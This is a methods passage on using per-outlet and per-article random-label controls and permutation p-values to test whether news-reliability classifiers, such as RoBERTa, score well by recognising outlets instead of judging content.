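1. Remove repeated articles from the whole collection before splitting it, as Verma did, so that no text appears in both the training and the test data.
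2. Divide each outlet's articles at random, with 80 for training and 20 for testing, and keep this division for every run on the random split.
3. Train the model on the gold labels and record its accuracy on the 800 test articles.
4. Pick 20 of the 40 outlets at random and label them "reliable". Label the other 20 "unreliable". Copy each outlet's new label to all its articles, in both the training and the test data, and save the result so that the labels stay the same throughout training.
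5. Train the same model again with the same settings. Start from the same point as in step 3, such as the public version of RoBERTa, because a model that has already trained on the gold labels may keep some of what it learned.
6. Score the test articles against their new labels.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with new draws.

Every outlet has 100 articles, so each label always covers 2,000 of them and the chance level stays at 50%.

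Two further runs check the set-up. The first uses per-article random labels on the same split. With 800 test articles, about 95% of its scores should fall between 46.5% and 53.5%. In *Knowing Before Answering*, where chance was 33.3%, such scores ranged from 32.6% to 34.1%.

The second check uses per-outlet random labels on an outlet-disjoint split, for example with 32 outlets for training and eight for testing, and equal numbers of each label on both sides. The average should again be 50%, but single scores vary far more. If the model labels every article from four of the test outlets "reliable" and every article from the other four "unreliable", its score depends on how the eight outlet labels fall. In nearly half of all draws, it will be 25% or lower, or 75% or higher. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar spread when it reduced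 each person's recordings to a single average and shuffled the diagnoses 100 times. In a comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people, the shuffled scores averaged 0.507, with a standard deviation of 0.114. One draw is therefore weak evidence of whether an outlet-disjoint run is working.

Researchers should also train on the gold labels with the outlet-disjoint split, because that score helps them interpret the others.

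### What the possible results mean

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Per-article random labels score clearly above chance | Texts recur in the training and test data, or the labels contain a mistake. Fix this before reading anything else. |
| Gold score high, per-outlet random scores near chance | Source cues are of little use to the model under these settings, unless training was too short for it to learn arbitrary labels. The gold score probably comes from features that outlets with the same label share. |
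| Per-outlet random scores high, gold score above nearly all of them | The model can recognise outlets, and the gold labels also follow something that outlets share. It may be reliability, but also topic, style or country. |
| Per-outlet random scores high, gold score in the middle of them | Recognising outlets could explain the whole gold score. The control gives no evidence of anything else. |
| Gold score and random scores all close to 100% | The scores leave too little room for a difference. Use the outlet-disjoint gold score instead. |
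| Outlet-disjoint random scores average above chance | Some outlets have articles on both sides of the split, or the label has leaked into the text. |
| Outlet-disjoint random scores average below chance | The two labels are probably out of balance between training and test data. |

To decide whether the gold score is above "nearly all" the others, researchers calculate a p-value:

p = (1 + number of draws that score at least as high as the gold labels) ÷ (1 + number of draws)

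Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, explain why the ones are added. The gold labelling is itself one of the possible labellings, so it belongs in the count. Leaving it out makes false findings more common, especially with only 25 to 100 draws. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, for example, the uncorrected fraction counts as significant if at most one draw reaches the gold score. If the gold labels are no easier to learn than any others, their score is equally likely to take any of 21 places in the ranking, so it will be first or second 9.5% of the time (2 in 21). With 100 draws the false-positive rate is 5.9%, and with the 1,000 that Chaibub Neto and colleagues used, the correction hardly matters.

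The formula also sets a minimum p-value, which depends on the number of draws. The minimum is 0.05 for 19 draws and 0.0099 for 100, the value the EEG study reported for Alzheimer's disease. Estimating the average random-label score takes fewer draws. If single scores have a standard deviation of three points, the average of ten is accurate to about one point.

When even ten training runs would take too much compute, researchers can train one model to name the outlet and look up the label of each outlet it names, as Ugail and colleagues did with patients and diagnoses. They can then score the same answers against thousands of random labellings without further training. The scores will usually be too low, because naming an outlet is harder than predicting one of two labels.

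A separate test is needed to show that the random-label score itself is above chance. The full version in Chaibub Neto and colleagues' preprint shuffles the data record by record 1,000 times and relabels the people 300 times after each shuffle, which means training 300,000 models. Their shortcut needs no extra training. It compares the median AUC from the ordinary control with the spread expected from guessing, whose standard deviation, if the model gives no two records the same score, is

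√((n + 1) ÷ (12 × n₁ × n₂))

Here n is the number of test records, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers with each label. For 800 articles, half with each label, the standard deviation is 0.020, so a median AUC above about 0.534 is evidence that the model recognises outlets. A lower median does not rule out recognition. In one simulation, the shortcut missed a weak effect that the full test detected.

### Estimating how often the model recognises the outlet

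You can turn the random-label score into a rough recognition rate. Zhou and colleagues did not make the calculation below, but it uses numbers from their 2021 results.

Let q be the probability that a model recognises the outlet of a test article, and suppose that it guesses whenever it does not. Its accuracy on per-outlet random labels, a, is then

a = q + (1 − q)/2

which gives

q = 2a − 1

A model trained on gold labels has something to fall back on when it does not recognise the outlet, because outlets with the same label may share topics, style or standards of reporting. If f is its accuracy on those articles, its accuracy on the gold labels, g, is

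g = q + (1 − q)f

The outlet-disjoint gold score estimates f, because a model cannot recognise an outlet it has never seen. The table applies both formulas to the three models that Zhou and colleagues tested. All figures except q are percentages.

| Model | Random-label accuracy (a) | Recognition rate (q) | Accuracy on new outlets (f) | Predicted gold accuracy | Observed gold accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
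| Logistic regression, title | 66.29 | 0.33 | 67.18 | 77.9 | 77.45 |
| RoBERTa, title | 74.37 | 0.49 | 70.40 | 84.8 | 85.22 |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 95.04 | 0.90 | 80.36 | 98.1 | 96.94 |

The predictions are within half a point of the real scores for the two title-only models and about one point too high for the full-text model. A model that recognises some outlets and uses shared features for the rest would therefore produce similar scores to the real ones.

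The close match is partly luck, because f varied widely between the five outlet-disjoint runs. Moving f up or down by one standard deviation gives predictions from 75.1% to 80.7% for logistic regression, and from 82.6% to 87.0% for RoBERTa with titles. The full-text result hardly tests the formula, because with q at 0.90 the predicted gold accuracy is between 95% and 100% for any f from 50% to 100%.

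### Why a small gap says little about content

Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the gap between the gold score and the random-label score, which is also the selectivity:

g − a = (1 − q)(f − 1/2)

The gap depends on two factors, f − 1/2 and 1 − q. Only f − 1/2 relates to what outlets share, while 1 − q shrinks as the model gets better at recognising outlets. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

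| Recognition rate (q) | Gap if f is 70% | Gap if f is 90% | Gap if f is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14 | 28 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A model that recognises 90% of outlets and classifies all the remaining articles correctly has a gap of only five points. A two-point gap therefore means that the model could usually rely on the outlet, and does not measure how well it can classify articles by their content.

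Solving for f corrects for this:

f = 1/2 + (g − a) ÷ (2(1 − a))

For Zhou and colleagues' models, the estimated fallback accuracy f is 66.6% for logistic regression, 71.2% for RoBERTa with titles and 69.2% for RoBERTa with full text. These estimates are similar even though the gap is 1.9 points for the full-text model and 11 points for the other two. But the estimate becomes very unstable when a is close to 100%. If the full-text model had scored one point higher on the gold labels, its f would have been 79% instead of 69%.

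### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume that a model either recognises an article's outlet or does not, but it may only narrow the source down to a few similar outlets. In the earlier example of five health websites, a model could name the right site only 20% of the time, but its score of 69% on the sites' random labels gives a q of 0.38. It is safer to read q as a measure of how much source cues help with arbitrary labels than as the share of outlets a model could name.

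They also assume that a model recognises outlets equally often whichever labels it trains on. A model trained on gold labels gains less from telling similar outlets apart, so its true recognition rate may be lower. Even when it does recognise an outlet, the article's content may lead to the same answer. The formula for g counts all such articles as answered by recognition, so q is not the share of the gold score that depends on source cues.

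Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, give a similar warning about a different baseline. They trained a neural network to identify which gene was altered in a mouse from a scan of its skull, using scans pooled from many studies. The network was 84.8% accurate. A simple model given only records such as the study and the breed of mouse reached 72.0%. They describe the 72.0% as a lower bound on how accurately the gene can be predicted from the source, not as a measure of how much of the network's accuracy came from the source.

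They looked at the network's mistakes for more direct evidence. Of its 20 errors, 18 confused genes that the same study had examined in the same breed. Random errors would have produced about two such confusions. A network that recognised only the study and breed would make these mistakes, but one that recognised real similarities between related genes might make them too.

Taking f from an outlet-disjoint split adds uncertainty. The articles whose outlet a model fails to recognise may be unusual, such as very short items or agency copy, and harder to classify than a typical article from a new outlet. That would make the predicted gold score too high, as it was for full-text RoBERTa. But the outlet-disjoint model trains on fewer outlets, which may make f too low. f also reflects topic and style that similar outlets share, so it does not measure judgement of content alone.

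Finally, the formulas assume that guessing scores 50%. For any other chance level c,

q = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

RoBERTa's recognition rate on Zhou and colleagues' data is 0.49 with titles and 0.90 with full text. If shuffling had left 69% of the examples with the same label, those rates would be 0.17 and 0.84.

### Draws that resemble the gold labels

A random draw matches the gold labels for some outlets by chance. In the 40-outlet example, 10 of the 20 reliable outlets keep the label "reliable" on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. When exactly 10 do, knowing which outlets are reliable does not help a model predict the new labels. But in about one draw in nine, at least 13 or at most 7 of the reliable outlets keep their label. A model that judged reliability perfectly and never recognised an outlet could then score 65% or more on the random labels, either by predicting the gold labels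 or by reversing them.

Averaged over all draws, such a model would score about 56%, and the formula would wrongly give it a recognition rate of 0.12. With eight outlets, its average score would be 63%. *Robust multi-group gene set analysis with few replicates* describes the same problem in genetics, where relabellings almost identical to the true labels let real biological differences "leak" into the null distribution.

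One remedy is to keep only draws in which exactly half of the outlets of each kind keep their label, as Jamalabadi and colleagues did with brain recordings. This works well for estimating recognition, but it makes the p-value unreliable. A permutation test compares the gold labelling with others that could equally well have been the true one. If researchers select draws by how far they differ from the gold labels, the gold labelling no longer belongs in the set, because it keeps every label instead of half and would fail the selection rule. Hemerik and Goeman warn that tests of this kind can produce too many false findings.

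Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, put a limit on the damage. They prove that at a threshold α, the rate of false findings is at most

2α(1 − 1/B) + 2/B

where B is the largest set of labellings in which every pair differs in this balanced way. They expect B to grow roughly in proportion to the number of outlets. For large datasets, the rate is therefore at most about double the intended one. If B is about 40 for 40 outlets, the guarantee at a threshold of 0.05 is only about 15%.

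Researchers can avoid the problem by using two sets of draws. Draws that match the gold labels for exactly half of the outlets give the better estimate of q, and unrestricted draws give a valid p-value.

### Too few outlets

The number of outlets limits how small a p-value can be, however many draws the researchers make. *Cross-Scale Convergence in Epigenetic Gene Regulation* notes the same limit for studies of matched tissue samples. The limit is even tighter for news, because reversing every gold label leaves the task just as easy. The reversed labelling gets the same score as the gold one, apart from random variation in training, so at least two labellings, including the gold one itself, always score as high as the gold one.

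| Outlets, half with each label | Possible labellings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 6 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 8 | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 10 | 252 | 2/252 = 0.008 |

With six outlets, no result can be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With eight, a result can be significant only if the gold labels score higher than every other labelling except their mirror image. If another labelling ties with them, so does its mirror image, and the p-value rises to 4/70, or 0.057. Researchers with so few outlets can train on every possible labelling instead of drawing labellings at random. Each labelling scores the same as its mirror image, so 35 training runs cover all 70.

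### Outlets of unequal size

When outlets differ in size, the simplest way to keep the labels balanced is to take the same number of articles from every outlet before the first run. The gold and random-label models then train on the same texts, which they would not if researchers discarded different articles after each draw.

If this would discard too much data, they can keep all the articles and accept only draws in which each label covers, say, 48% to 52% of the training articles and of the test articles. The number of outlets with each label should stay the same as in the gold data. Unlike the rule about matching half of the gold labels, this balance rule depends only on the outlets' sizes, so the p-value stays valid as long as the gold labelling also meets the rule. If the gold labelling does not meet it, its chance level differs from that of the draws, and comparing their accuracies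 is misleading.

### Settings chosen on the gold labels

Researchers who tune a model on gold labels have to repeat the tuning for each random draw of labels, using validation articles that carry the new labels. In Alve's simulations, only 5% of shuffled runs exceeded an AUC of 0.667 without this step, and repeating the search among eight models raised that threshold to 0.719. A gold-label AUC of 0.70 would therefore look significant only if the researchers had not repeated the tuning.

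The length of training needs care because neural networks often learn general patterns before exceptions. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained small networks on data with some wrong labels. Accuracy on new examples peaked after three to six passes through the data, but the networks began to memorise the wrong labels only after 10 to 12 passes and were halfway through memorising them after 18 to 23. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on additions, some with wrong answers, first gave the correct sum for nearly all of the wrongly labelled additions and memorised the wrong answers later. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* found this delay in both BERT and RoBERTa.

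Researchers who stop training when accuracy on the gold labels peaks may stop too early for random labels and underestimate how well the model can recognise outlets. Per-outlet random labels probably need less extra training, because all of an outlet's articles share the same label and habits, but none of these experiments tested that. Researchers can check by letting some random-label runs continue and reporting the scores at both the usual stopping point and the later one. The first score measures what the model can learn about outlets in an ordinary training run, and the second measures what it could learn with more time.

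### Shuffling only the training labels

The new labels must apply to the test articles too. *Note2Narr*, which describes a system that writes narratives about students from school counsellors' notes, used a different control. The researchers shuffled the labels among the training students 200 times, retrained a text classifier each time and scored it against the true labels of other students. The average AUC was 0.509, compared with 0.739 when the classifier was trained on the real labels.

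This control shows that the classifier's score depends on correct training labels. On news articles split at random, it would hide source recognition. A model could learn that the Harbour Courier is "unreliable" and recognise every Courier article in the test data, but the gold label for those articles would still be "reliable". Over many draws, its accuracy would average 50%, the same as for a model that recognised nothing.

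### Scores below chance

A score well below 50% usually comes from how the labels were split between training and test data. Suppose four of eight outlets are labelled "reliable" and four "unreliable", and the researchers train on seven and test on the eighth. If the test outlet is "reliable", the training outlets include three "reliable" and four "unreliable". A model that has learned nothing useful will tend to predict the more common training label, "unreliable", which is wrong. The same happens in reverse when the test outlet is "unreliable".

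Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured this effect on random data. Logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while a random forest scored 0.48. The bias disappeared when the training and test data had the same balance of labels. When that is impossible, as with a single test outlet, they suggest removing one randomly chosen training example whose label is the opposite of the test example's. In the example with eight outlets, this leaves three of each kind for training.

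The chance level can differ from 0.5 for other reasons too. *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows* shuffled stress labels within each person's recordings. The AUC averaged about 0.48 on two datasets but 0.298 on a third, where people differed greatly in how often they were labelled as stressed. On that third dataset, an AUC of 0.45 with the real labels would look worse than guessing if compared with 0.5, but it would be well above the shuffled-label average.
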